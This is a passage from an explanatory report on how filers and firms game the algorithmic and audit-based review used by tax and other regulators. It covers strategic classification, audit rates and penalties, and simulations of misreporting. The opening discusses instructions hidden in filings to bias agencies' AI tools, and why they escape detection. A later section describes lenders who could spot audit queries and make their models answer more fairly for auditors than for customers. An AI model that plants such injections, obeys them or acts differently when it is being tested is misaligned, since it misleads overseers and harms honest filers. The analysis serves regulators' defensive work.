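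However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how many people have tried. A judge discovered Elliott's attempt after noticing a gap on the page while reading a paper copy. An agency that processes thousands of electronic files might never get the chance to notice such a gap. A successful injection is also less likely to be discovered, because a filing with a low selection score may never reach an examiner.

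The agency may not keep the evidence either. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) quotes a US government solicitation under which the data from AI-generated reports will not be saved. Without that data, nobody could check whether a bid had influenced the model. The law firm also describes a company that accused an agency of improperly relying on AI to evaluate bids, then dropped the argument, apparently because it lacked the information to support it. That case did not involve prompt injection, but a competitor who suspected an injection would face the same difficulty.

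Outsiders often don't know which agencies use AI. Federal agencies listed thousands of AI uses for 2025, but *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), an opinion article in Washington Technology, argues that civilian agencies still don't meet disclosure requirements for AI, including for tools that evaluate bids. An agency that found an injection might also keep quiet to avoid encouraging others or revealing how its review works. Courts usually publish their reasons, which may partly explain why the confirmed cases come from courts.

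Even an agency that looked for hidden instructions would need a large sample to rule out a problem. Suppose filers hid them as often as the job applicants did, in about 1 filing in 1,400. An agency that checked 1,000 filings with a perfect detector would have about an even chance of finding none. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was lower, it would need to check about 4,200 filings and find none.

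Finding a hidden instruction also doesn't show who put it there. Bush and Gray note that third parties can submit documents for a patent application, and that applicants often include references and translations written by others. A competitor could plant text in one of these to bias the examiner's tools against the applicant. A tax return may likewise come with invoices, contracts or letters that the taxpayer did not write. The agency would have to trace the text to its source before penalising the filer.

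## How should filings be scored if filers will adjust them?

An agency can strip hidden text out of a file, but the filer still chooses the figures and wording that remain. Researchers in strategic classification look for scoring rules that still work after people have adjusted to them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic model. It begins with the finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

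The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can then change his data, at a cost that both players know. Jury succeeds when the rule gives the changed data the result that the original data deserved. Jury moves first and can't change the rule afterwards, like a regulator that commits to an audit policy.

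### Moving the threshold

As an invented example, suppose an agency gives each filing a compliance score, where higher is better (the opposite of the IRS's selection score). A filer who just meets the rules has a true score of 50, and the agency clears every filing that scores at least 50. Clearance is worth 10 to the filer, and each faked point costs 2, so a filer will fake up to 5 points to get it. Filers with true scores between 45 and 50 therefore fake enough points to reach 50. If there are 100 filers for each point on the scale, the agency clears 500 filings that break the rules.

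If the agency raises the threshold to 55, a filer with a true score of 49 has to fake 6 points. That costs 12, which is more than clearance is worth. Only filers with true scores of 50 or more now clear the threshold, so the agency has separated the two groups perfectly.

The problem is solved as measured by Jury's payoff in the model, which counts only correct decisions and leaves out what filers spend. The 500 compliant filers between 50 and 55 now have to add points too. A filer at 52 spends 6 to get a clearance that an accurate filing should have earned, and together the 500 spend 2,500.

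The perfect separation also depends on everyone having the same costs, because no single threshold is right for filers whose costs differ. A large firm with specialists might pay 1 to fake each point, while a sole trader pays 4. The firm can afford to fake 10 points and the sole trader only 2.5. With the threshold at 55, a firm with a true score of 46 can pass, but a sole trader with a true score of 52 can't.

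An audit reduces the gain from faking instead. If it catches a fake with probability 0.2, removes the benefit and imposes a penalty of 20, the expected benefit falls from 10 to

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

The largest score change worth faking is now 2 points instead of 5. For the large firm it is 4 points and for the sole trader 1, so the difference between them shrinks from 7.5 points to 3. If the chance of being caught rises to one in three, the expected benefit of faking is zero and nobody does it, however little it costs. The agency can then put the threshold back at 50.

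| Threshold | Chance of catching a fake | Non-compliant filers cleared | Loss to compliant filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 500 | 0 |
| 55 | None | 0 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 20% | 160 | 0 |
| 52 | 20% | 0 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 33% | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 52 combined with a 20 percent chance of detection keeps out every noncompliant filer, but the 200 compliant filers between 50 and 52 have to pad their scores, and the audit catches 40 of them. Three-quarters of the 1,600 loss comes from the risk of being caught, and the rest comes from the padding itself. The last row shows no loss only because the table leaves out the cost of the audits and assumes that they never accuse an honest filer.

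### Choosing inputs by the cost of faking them

Hardt and colleagues get their clearest result when each possible filing has a price, *g*, and moving from filing *x* to filing *y* costs the difference:

cost(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *g*(*y*) − *g*(*x*)}

For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books is free. Under this condition, the agency can do no better than rank filings by what their contents would cost to acquire and choose a cut-off. It needs past cases with known outcomes only to set the cut-off. For each possible cut-off, it works out which filers would change their filings to meet it, then chooses the one that produces the fewest errors. An item that costs nothing to fake adds nothing to a filing's total cost, so it gets no weight, however well it predicted compliance before anyone knew about the rule.

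Real costs may not fit this pattern. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large problem. This holds even if the agency knows which filers comply. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a good approximation for a particular tax form.

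Regulators may need only rough estimates of how hard or damaging it would be for filers to change each feature of a filing. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated this burden for each of 15 features. For example, removing a web link is a heavy burden for a spammer because the message loses its purpose, while adding words is easy. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimates were wrong. But they simulated the spammers' responses, and they call their estimates "rather arbitrary".

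Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, estimate the costs from data instead. In the simplest version of their model, the score is *α* + *βx*, where *x* is one input and *β* is its weight. If changing the input gets steadily more expensive, with *c* measuring how quickly, a person changes it from *x* to

*x*\* = *x* + *β*/*c*

With a weight of 2 and a cost of 4, the input rises by 0.5. Björkegren and colleagues fit *α* and *β* to *x*\*, the values that people will have once the rule is in use, rather than to the original values of *x*, as in an ordinary regression.

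If all filers had the same *c*, they would all raise the input by the same amount, and the agency could subtract it. But when *c* differs between filers, a high value may reflect either a better record or more skill at gaming. The method therefore tends to put less weight on inputs that are easy to change, because differences in ability distort those inputs the most.

Their simulations also show why retraining is an unreliable substitute for anticipating manipulation. In one simulation with three inputs, an ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new data cut the error to about 1,500, but the next round brought it back to 4,200. After a thousand rounds, the error still swung between about 1,100 and 8,400. The rule that anticipated manipulation had an error of about 7 both in training and in use. The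 researchers chose a case where manipulation does great damage, so errors this large are not typical. The pattern still matters to an agency because each retrained rule looked accurate on the data used to build it.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, notes that an input that is easy to change can still be useful if the people it should favour can change it more easily than everyone else. For example, Anna, the plumber who corrected her mistake, can keep a mileage log in a few minutes a week, while David would have to invent months of trips that match his jobs and fuel bills. An agency that asks for the log learns something from this difference in effort, even though both could produce one.

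### The Kenyan phone experiment

Some lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitates this, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts.

In some weeks participants received the same payment whatever they did. In others the app offered them a reward for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. The researchers compared the two kinds of week to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

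Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list the estimates in an online appendix. If we put them into the formula above and ignore differences between people, a reward of one US cent per action would add about 29 outgoing texts a week, but only 2 outgoing calls and 1 incoming call. Incoming texts were almost as easy to increase as outgoing ones, perhaps because people who send more texts get more replies. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. People who described themselves as good with technology found it easier to change their behaviour.

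The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income or some other characteristic. The app used a standard rule for some people and a rule designed to withstand manipulation for others. Some people saw only which characteristic the app was predicting, while others also saw the formula, with sliders for working out how much each change in their phone use would earn.

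Seeing the formula made gaming easier. It reduced the standard rule's performance by 23 percent and the robust rule's by 9.3 percent. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that the robust rule removed 59 percent of the loss, with a standard error of 18.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent.

Few tax agencies could pay people to experiment with their returns, but a survey might partly replace such an experiment. The researchers asked people hypothetical questions about changing their phone use, then built a scoring rule from the answers. When people knew the formula for guessing income, the researchers' model predicted a typical error of $3.88 for a standard rule, $3.64 for the survey-based rule and $3.59 for the rule based on the experiment. With the formula hidden, all three had an error of about $3.58. For guessing intelligence, however, the survey-based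 rule was no better than the standard one. These figures are the model's predictions, not results from people who faced the survey-based rule, but they suggest an agency could learn something by asking accountants and former auditors which lines of a return are easiest to change.

The participants couldn't lie to the app, because it recorded what their phones did. They gamed it the way Carla gamed the tax agency, by changing their conduct to suit the rule. David can type a false figure in seconds, so the main deterrent to faking a tax return is what happens if the agency checks it. The experiment supports the general method, but it had no audits or penalties, so an agency can't use it to estimate how much accuracy the method would save.

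### Designing the score and the checks together

When an agency puts less weight on an input because people can fake it, the agency loses information, and honest filers lose the benefit of a fact that counted in their favour. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a decision-maker who can also check the input may not have to give it up.

For each item, they calculate what a person saves by faking it instead of meeting the standard honestly:

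*D* = *h* − *gc*/*w*

Here *h* is the cost of meeting the standard honestly, *g* is the number of points the person is short, *c* is the cost of faking one unit of the item, and *w* is the item's weight in the score. A check catches the fake with probability *p*, and a person who is caught loses *L*, which includes the approval. Faking is no longer worthwhile when *p* × *L* is at least *D*.

The applicant in their loan example is 1 point short. If the lender gives assets a weight of 1, inflating them costs the applicant 0.2 and earning the credential costs 0.6, so faking saves 0.4. The penalty for getting caught is 2, so the lender has to catch at least 20 percent of such fakes to deter them. If the lender doubles the weight and the applicant is still 1 point short, half as much faking is enough. The saving rises to 0.5 and the necessary catch rate to 25 percent. At a weight of one-third,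 faking costs as much as the credential, so no checks are needed. The lender can therefore compare the value of the extra information from a higher weight with the cost of the extra checks.

Checks matter most when an input has a ceiling. If a form asks only whether the filer holds a licence, the agency can't demand more than a yes, so it can't raise the threshold as it could raise a required score from 50 to 55. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti construct such a case, in which no fixed cut-off does better than rejecting everyone, but a perfect, free audit would make every decision correct. Checking could help little if the input is only weakly informative or has no upper limit.

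The amount of gaming that remains at the best audit rate depends on how much people would lose if caught. Suppose 100 people would each gain 1 by faking, and their losses if caught are spread evenly between 2 and 10. An audit costs the agency 2, and deterring one person is worth 1. (These numbers are mostly invented, but the rule for who is deterred comes from the paper.) If the agency audits 25 percent, it deters the 75 people who would lose at least 4, for a net gain of 25. To deter the other 25 people, it would have to audit 50 percent, and the cost of the extra audits would reduce the net gain to zero. The best single rate is 25 percent, which leaves the 25 people with the least to lose still faking.

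An agency may also want credit for the fakes it catches, but that doesn't necessarily justify more audits. In this example, the best audit rate falls slightly, to just under 24 percent, because the agency would have caught some of the deterred people anyway.

The choice between frequent checks and heavy penalties, which came up in the inspection game, also depends on how quickly the harm of a false accusation grows with the penalty. Consider 1,000 filers, of whom 800 comply and 200 could each gain 1 by faking. A loss of 4 with a 25 percent chance of detection just deters them, and so does a loss of 10 with a 10 percent chance. Checking costs 0.24 per filer at the full rate, and each check is a tenth as likely to flag a compliant filer as to catch a fake. Each wrong decision costs the agency 1, and the harm to the person accused is a quarter of the square of the loss. (All of these costs are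 invented.)

| | Loss of 4, 25% detection | Loss of 10, 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | 60 | 24 |
| Compliant filers wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Agency's total cost | 80 | 32 |
| Harm to those wrongly flagged | 80 | 200 |
| Total cost to everyone | 160 | 232 |

An agency that counts only its own costs will choose the heavier penalty. It will accuse fewer innocent people, but each accusation will do much more damage, and the total cost will be higher. If the gain from faking doubled, the policy with the lowest total cost would double the detection rate and leave the penalty unchanged. This last result depends on the assumed relationship between penalties and harm, which an agency would have to estimate.

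The results also assume that the chance of detection depends on which items a person fakes, not on how much. This doesn't fit a system like the IRS's line-by-line model, where a larger gap attracts more attention. When larger fakes are easier to catch, a filer may do better by spreading the faking across several lines. If an audit catches a full-sized fake 80 percent of the time and a half-sized one 20 percent of the time, it has only a 36 percent chance of catching at least one of two half-sized fakes on separate lines. An agency that checks each line separately should also look at how the gaps add up across the return.

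### Third-party data and the next line down

Third-party data are among the hardest inputs to fake, because the filer needs someone else's help. A plumber who wants to hide wages from a part-time job would have to persuade the employer to misreport them too. This protection is weaker when the filer controls the other party, such as a related company, or when both gain from the false report.

Better data on one line of a filing can also shift cheating to another line. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, if the lender catches 20 percent of inflated assets but never checks income, the applicant can inflate income at a cost of 0.3 instead of earning the credential at a cost of 0.6. To make honesty the cheapest choice, the lender must also catch at least 15 percent of inflated incomes.

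This is what Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found among the Ecuadorian firms that corrected their revenue but claimed higher costs. The tax depends on profit, so a correction to revenue can look like a success while raising little money. For example, a firm might report revenue of 100 and costs of 80, when its customers' records show revenue of 130. If it corrects its revenue and raises its costs to 108, the agency has closed a gap of 30 but taxable profit has risen by only 2. (The amounts are invented.)

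Higher reported costs may sometimes be genuine. A firm that left out some of its sales may also have left out the materials it bought for them, and will want to claim those once it has to declare the revenue. The agency would have to check invoices or suppliers' records to find out how much of the increase was false. Whether or not the costs are genuine, the agency should judge a new source of data by the change in tax due rather than by the number of revenue figures corrected.

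Some firms will also work out what the agency knows. A firm that makes half its sales by card and half in cash, and knows that the agency receives only the card records, can report the card sales accurately and hide the cash. Its return would then match the agency's data exactly.

### Evidence that the other side doesn't know about

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in audits of companies' own models. A regulator might test a lender's model by sending it loan applications and checking whether it approves men and women at the same rate. But the lender could recognise the test and give fairer answers than its real customers get, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road.

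Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore add a second test. The auditor uses prior knowledge about which answers an honest model could plausibly give to check whether the company's answers are plausible as well as fair. They prove that this approach fails if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, because the company can then choose answers that pass both tests, as long as any exist. An auditor who relies on a public dataset gives the company that knowledge.

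One proposed remedy is for the auditor to keep a private set of cases for which it already knows the right answers. For example, in an audit of 100 men and 100 women, a lender's real model might approve 60 men and 40 women and make 20 mistakes, where the auditor accepts up to 30. To look fair, the lender approves 20 more women without knowing which of them should be approved. This corrects 4 wrong refusals but adds 16 wrong approvals, so the total rises to 32 mistakes and the auditor catches the manipulation.

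Now let the lender see the auditor's answers. It approves the 4 women it had wrongly refused and 6 others, then refuses 10 men it had wrongly approved. Both groups now have 50 approvals, and the number of mistakes falls to 12. The manipulated answers look fairer and more accurate than the honest ones. (The counts are invented to illustrate the proof.)

Private data give only partial protection. If the auditor had accepted up to 35 mistakes, the lender would have passed without seeing the answers. With a stricter limit, the auditor would catch more manipulation but could also accuse an honest company whose model makes more mistakes than expected. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that an honest company's model always looks plausible, which a real auditor can't take for granted. The analysis also makes the pessimistic assumption that the company can identify every test case and see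 all of them before it answers. An auditor who sends cases one at a time, disguised as ordinary customers, would be harder to fool.

The same weakness affects a review model that compares each return with what similar filers report. David's false claim passed such a comparison because he chose a figure close to what other plumbers claim. The agency has a better chance of catching him with information he doesn't know it has, such as fuel-card records or the locations of his jobs.

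## What can a firm learn from being reviewed repeatedly?

David files every year, so he may gradually find out what the agency knows. If an auditor asks for his fuel-card records, he learns that the agency can get them, and next year he can make his claim match them. If nobody audits him, he learns that a claim of $14,900 passed, and he may try $17,000. A firm that reports every quarter or files for hundreds of branches learns much faster.

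A firm can learn a test especially easily when the regulator keeps repeating it. Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents, reports that Japanese regulators judged how well Meta dealt with scams by searching its public library of adverts. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. One memo recorded four days in a row with no scam adverts found. Meta says there is nothing misleading about this, because it also removes those adverts from its platforms. That is a fair point about the deleted adverts, but the regulators could no longer use those searches to judge how many scams remained under other search terms.

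### When nobody audits the firm

A firm learns little from one unaudited filing but more from a long run of them. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the resources to audit. Each period without an audit makes a shortage of resources seem more likely.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a well-resourced inspector audits 30 percent of filings and a poorly resourced one audits 5 percent. The firm starts out 80 percent sure that its inspector is well resourced, so it puts the probability of an audit at 25 percent. Each unaudited filing multiplies the odds that the inspector is poorly resourced by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After four unaudited filings, the firm puts the probability of an audit at only 18.5 percent. In the inspection game, violating was worthwhile when the audit probability was below 20 percent, so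 a firm with those payoffs that considers only its current filing would now violate. After ten unaudited filings, the expected probability is 9 percent, even though the inspector's resources haven't changed.

An audit that finds nothing has the opposite effect. A well-resourced inspector is six times as likely to carry one out, so one clean audit after four missed ones would raise the expected probability to 27 percent. An agency can therefore deter violations by occasionally auditing firms that its review model always clears.

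Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, every firm that weighs the odds will break the rules after a long enough run without audits, even if a well-resourced inspector is trying as hard as possible. The run may have to be very long if firms care a lot about the future. The model assumes that a detected violation ends the relationship, which fits a revocable licence better than a tax return.

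### When inspectors visit often

Firms also learn from the audits they do get, as a trial with fish vendors in Chile shows. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with the national fisheries agency to vary how inspectors enforced the ban in 2015. They randomly chose 83 of 106 groups of market vendors for inspections, with a $200 fine for selling hake. They varied whether inspectors came on a fixed schedule or at unpredictable times, and whether they came once or twice a week. To measure what vendors were selling, they sent people posing as shoppers.

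The vendors found two ways around the inspections. Some hid the hake in a cooler, and others put fresh hake on ice and claimed that it dated from August, before the ban. Inspectors tended to accept that claim. Among vendors still selling hake, the share using the second method rose from 1.5 percent at the start of September to 71 percent in the last week. Some vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of inspected ones also used these methods, but none did in markets farther away, which suggests that vendors learn from each other.

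Unpredictable visits reduced the availability of hake, including hidden and iced fish, by 19 percentage points compared with the control markets. Visits on a fixed schedule reduced it by 6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Weekly visits reduced it by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7. These estimates have standard errors of 8 to 10 points, so the apparent advantage of weekly visits could be due to chance. Unpredictable schedules cost the agency about 10 percent more.

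A later version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, explains how more visits could backfire. In its model, a vendor who has had many visits expects more of them, but also knows more about avoiding a fine. If *v* is the gain from selling hake, *Ω* the fine, *θ* the expected chance of a visit, *g* the chance of avoiding the fine by hiding the fish, and *c* the cost of hiding it, the two ways of selling are worth

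openly: *v* − *Ωθ*

hidden: *v* − *Ωθ*(1 − *g*) − *c*

Suppose, using invented values, that *v* is 10, *Ω* is 40, *θ* is 0.3 and *c* is 2. Selling openly is worth −2, and hiding the fish is worth −1.6 if it avoids one fine in five. Both are losses, so the vendor stops selling. Once the vendor has learned to avoid half the fines, hiding is worth +2 and the vendor starts selling again, even though it expects as many visits as before.

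### Choosing when, how and about whom to report

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates some of the choices open to a firm that reports statistics about itself. The setting is loosely based on the EU's Digital Services Act, under which very large online platforms report on their content moderation every six months.

In the simulation, a firm files 12 reports over six years. Each report gives a rate and the number of cases it is based on. A higher rate is better for the firm. The true rate starts at 0.5 and moves up or down slightly at random between reports. The auditor checks some of the reports against the true rate.

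An honest report can differ from the true rate by chance, so the auditor allows a margin. If *m̂* is the reported rate, *m* the true rate, *n* the number of cases and *ε* any extra tolerance, the auditor flags a report when

|*m̂* − *m*| > *ε* + 1.96 × √(*m̂*(1 − *m̂*)/*n*)

Suppose a firm reports a rate of 0.5 and the auditor allows no extra tolerance. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.031. With 100 cases, it is 0.098. If the true rate is 0.45, the firm has overstated it by 0.05, so the auditor flags the report based on 1,000 cases but accepts the one based on 100. The auditor would accept this overstatement with any sample of up to 384 cases.

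Burnat and Davidson test five ways of misreporting. The firm can delay bad news by reporting the rate from two rounds earlier. It can adopt a favourable definition that always adds 0.05 to the rate. It can draw five estimates each time, as if it had tried five defensible definitions, and report the highest. When the true rate is below 0.4, it can cut the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and add 0.05, using the wider margin of error to hide the addition. Or it can report honestly when it knows an audit is coming and add 0.05 at other times, much as air pollution fell on monitored days in the United States.

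They combine these with five audit policies. The auditor can check a single report, every third report, or four reports chosen at random and announced in advance. It can check every third report and also flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the last policy, called escalation, it plans to check only the fifth and ninth reports, but checks every later report once it finds a gap above 0.04.

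The table shows the average number of reports the firm filed before the one the auditor flagged. A value of 12 means that the auditor never flagged a report.

| Firm's behaviour | Single audit | Every third report | Announced random dates | Every third, with minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old figures | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Favourable definition | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
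| Highest of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Small sample | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Honest on audit dates | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The small-sample row comes from a separate run with a true rate of about 0.3, so that the firm used the small sample every time. Delay helped the firm little on average because the true rate was as likely to rise as to fall. If the rate were steadily getting worse, old figures would make the firm look better than it was in every report.

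### Different failures need different remedies

The last two rows show different failures. In one, the auditor checks the misleading report but has too few cases to judge it, and in the other, it never checks a misleading report.

A minimum sample size solves the first problem. With 500 cases the margin is about 0.044, so an overstatement of 0.05 exceeds it. But the auditor would also flag an honest firm that has only 300 cases. Small samples also leave people out. When the auditor checked every third report, the benchmark's measure of misreporting about people covered by the unaudited reports fell from 400 with the favourable definition to 39 with the small sample. Its measure for people left out of the reports rose from 0 to 534. Burnat and Davidson warn that neither number measures actual harm, but an auditor who looked only at the people in the report could mistake this shift for an improvement.

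Escalation limits how long a firm can continue after the auditor has seen a problem. When the firm used the favourable definition, escalation left 4 reports unchecked, compared with 8 when the auditor checked every third one. But it used 8 audits instead of 4 and took longer to find the problem. When the firm used the small sample, the auditor saw a gap of 0.05 and started checking every report, but accepted all of them because the margin was still too wide.

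The auditor could detect overstatement better by combining results from several reports, because honest sampling errors tend to cancel out and a deliberate overstatement doesn't. For reported rates near 0.5, the margin for the average gap over eight reports of 100 cases each is about 0.035, so a consistent overstatement of 0.05 would stand out. Burnat and Davidson leave such policies for future work.

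A private random schedule deals with a firm that is honest only on audit dates. In 30 runs where the auditor kept the dates private, it caught the firm every time. It took 1.3 reports on average if the firm always overstated the rate, and 2.1 if the firm guessed four dates and reported honestly on those. A guess works only if all four dates are right, which has a probability of 1 in 495. Privacy would not help against the small sample, because the margin would be just as wide on a surprise date. (Whether the law allows a regulator to keep its schedule private is a separate question.)

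Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. When honest reports contained ordinary sampling error, each audit wrongly flagged about 5 percent of them. Over four audits, the auditor flagged between 17 and 20 percent of honest firms at least once. Widening the margin to allow for the number of audits kept this to 6.5 percent or less, but it also delayed detection. When the auditor checked every third report, the firm that picked the highest estimate submitted an average of 4.2 reports before the auditor caught it, compared with 2.7 under the narrower margin.

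### Firms that learn by trial and error

The benchmark's firms don't learn. Each follows a fixed plan, and the firm that is honest on audit dates knows those dates from the start. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates firms that have to find out what works. It studies computable rules, which regulators write so that software can apply them. These rules make compliance easier, but they may also make it easier to find the cheapest conduct that passes.

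Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. Each firm has a risk level, and the legal limit starts at 0.58. In each period, a firm chooses one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. It learns through Q-learning, which estimates each strategy's payoff in each situation and updates the estimate after every period. Firms also copy profitable competitors.

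The simulation compares five regimes, running each 30 times with different random numbers. The main measure is the share of firms that are within the limit by no more than 0.045. The simulation calculates this share twice, from the firms' actual conduct and from the scores the regulator sees.

| Regime | Conduct just inside the limit | Score just inside the limit | Consumer harm | Firms over the limit |
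|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rules | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0.223 |
| Computable rules | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Computable rules with regular updates | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
| Computable rules with a learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Computable rules with anti-gaming measures | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.211 |

When the rules became computable, the share of firms just inside the limit rose by 0.044 when measured by actual conduct and by 0.122 when measured by the scores. Most of the apparent rise came from more precise measurement. A regulator that saw only the scores would think firms had moved towards the limit nearly three times as much as they had.

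Updating the rules reduced harm slightly but hardly changed how many firms stayed close to the limit. The learning regulator, which also used Q-learning, had the fewest firms over the limit. But it changed the rules far more than any other regime, which would burden honest firms too.

The anti-gaming regime updates the rules, makes audits less predictable and adds an outcome check. This check can trigger an intervention when there are signs of harm, even if the firm's score is within the limit. The expected number of audits is the same as in the other regimes at that audit rate. Conduct near the limit fell to 0.380 and harm fell to 0.177, both still slightly higher than under ambiguous rules. About 80 percent of firms still used strategies that He classes as edge behaviour, down from 87 percent under plain computable rules.

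### Why the outcome check did more than randomisation

He removed each part of the anti-gaming regime in turn, using 12 seeds. Removing the outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing randomisation raised it only to 0.179. With both removed, harm was 0.196 even with a one-third higher audit rate.

The reason is that much of the harm in the model comes from conduct within the limit. One strategy exploits loopholes while keeping the firm 0.04 below the limit, and it does more than three times as much harm as ordinary compliance. A surprise audit against the limit will not detect this strategy, however well the regulator hides the date. An outcome check can make the strategy unprofitable because it measures harm directly. In the full regime, the outcome check triggered in 9.2 percent of cases, while audits against the limit detected violations in 3.7 percent.

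Randomisation probably also added less because audits in the model are already probabilistic. Its firms have no fixed calendar to learn, unlike the Chilean vendors or the benchmark firm that knew the audit dates. The result therefore does not justify publishing an audit schedule.

A regulator must also be able to observe the outcome. A medicines regulator can look for side effects in hospital records, and the researchers in Chile could send shoppers to buy the banned fish. A tax agency often has no similar outcome to observe for claims like David's, so a random audit may be the closest substitute.

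### Built-in results and real tests

Both simulations use synthetic data, and many of their results follow directly from the assumptions. In the benchmark, for example, the auditor can't catch a firm that is always honest on audit dates, and an overstatement of 0.05 always fits inside a margin of 0.098. These results can help find weaknesses in a policy, but they don't show how often firms misreport. The benchmark also gives the auditor the exact true rate, whereas a real auditor would have to estimate it and would make more mistakes.

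The benchmark doesn't include gains, penalties or the cost of misreporting either, so it can't show which behaviour a firm would choose. A platform that suddenly reported on 100 cases instead of 1,000 might attract attention, so a sensible firm might change its definition instead.

He is the sole author of the second study and chose the cost and harm of every strategy. The outcome check was likely to reduce harm because, in the model, harmful conduct is profitable and the regulator receives a noisy, partly delayed signal of that harm. The rise in conduct near the limit also depends on the model's definition of "computable", which includes faster adjustment by firms and easier copying as well as more precise scores. In a 12-seed test, the share near the limit was 0.376 with only the more precise scores and 0.413 with the whole package.

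The result also depends on how "near" is defined. When He widened the band from 0.045 to 0.08, the increase due to computable rules shrank to 0.012 and the reduction from the anti-gaming measures disappeared. This doesn't refute the result, because the wider band includes firms that comply by a wider margin, but a regulator that chose the wrong band could miss the effect. The reported significance tests measure variation between random seeds, so they provide no evidence about real firms.

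To test the benchmark's predictions, a regulator could wait until firms had filed several reports, choose some at random, and check them against the original records. If firms were exploiting the schedule, the gaps between reports and records would be larger in periods when they hadn't expected an audit. The regulator could also check whether samples shrank or definitions changed when the true rate got worse. Researchers have already found inconsistencies in the moderation data that platforms submit under the Digital Services Act, but Burnat and Davidson note that this work does not establish whether the inconsistencies were deliberate.

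A regulator could test the second simulation by introducing a computable rule in some regions before others and measuring conduct independently of the new scores. If the scores moved closer to the limit but conduct didn't, the change would be only in how conduct was measured. To compare the two anti-gaming measures, the regulator could randomly assign some offices to outcome checks and others to surprise audits, with the same budget. The trial should run long enough for firms to adapt, since even the Chilean vendors needed a few weeks to find the loopholes.

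## How much of the review method should be public?

A firm that files often can work out part of an agency's method even if the agency publishes nothing. Publication would tell the firm more, but would also help people who aren't trying to manipulate the review, such as a taxpayer who thinks the model used wrong data or a judge who has to decide whether the agency followed the law. The balance of benefit and risk differs for each piece of information an agency might release.

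| What the agency could publish | What a filer could do with it | What others lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses a model | Little, though it may encourage prompt injection | People can't challenge a tool they don't know about |
| The legal standard | Comply with it | Nobody can tell what the law requires |
| The inputs | Concentrate on the lines that count and match the third-party data | An affected person can't correct wrong data |
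| The weights or prompt | Test drafts until one passes | A court can't check how the model treats relevant facts |
| The threshold | Stop just short of it, if the filer can estimate its own score | The public can't see where the agency draws the line |
| The audit schedule | Behave well on the right days | Very little, if the agency reports the audits afterwards |
| Error rates | Little with an overall rate, more with a breakdown by type of violation | Outsiders can't tell whether the model works |
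| Reasons for one decision | Correct the filing, or disguise the same problem better next time | The person can't contest the decision properly |

Some details of a review method are dangerous to publish mainly in combination. Colombian officials could place a family just below the cutoff because they knew both the cutoff and the formula. If a tax agency published its threshold but kept its formula secret, David wouldn't know how close his return was to an audit.

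An agency can also publish the effects of a threshold without publishing the threshold. In the earlier invented example of 100,000 filings, the model caught 4,000 violations and wrongly flagged 9,500 other filings. A higher threshold might catch 3,000 and wrongly flag 3,800. Without knowing either threshold, people can debate whether sparing 5,700 honest filers is worth missing 1,000 more violations. Engstrom and colleagues think public comment may be most useful on this choice, because it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Publishing results for each type of violation is riskier. If the agency announced that its model caught 90 percent of hidden wages but only 20 percent of inflated vehicle costs, David would know that he was less likely to be caught inflating vehicle costs.

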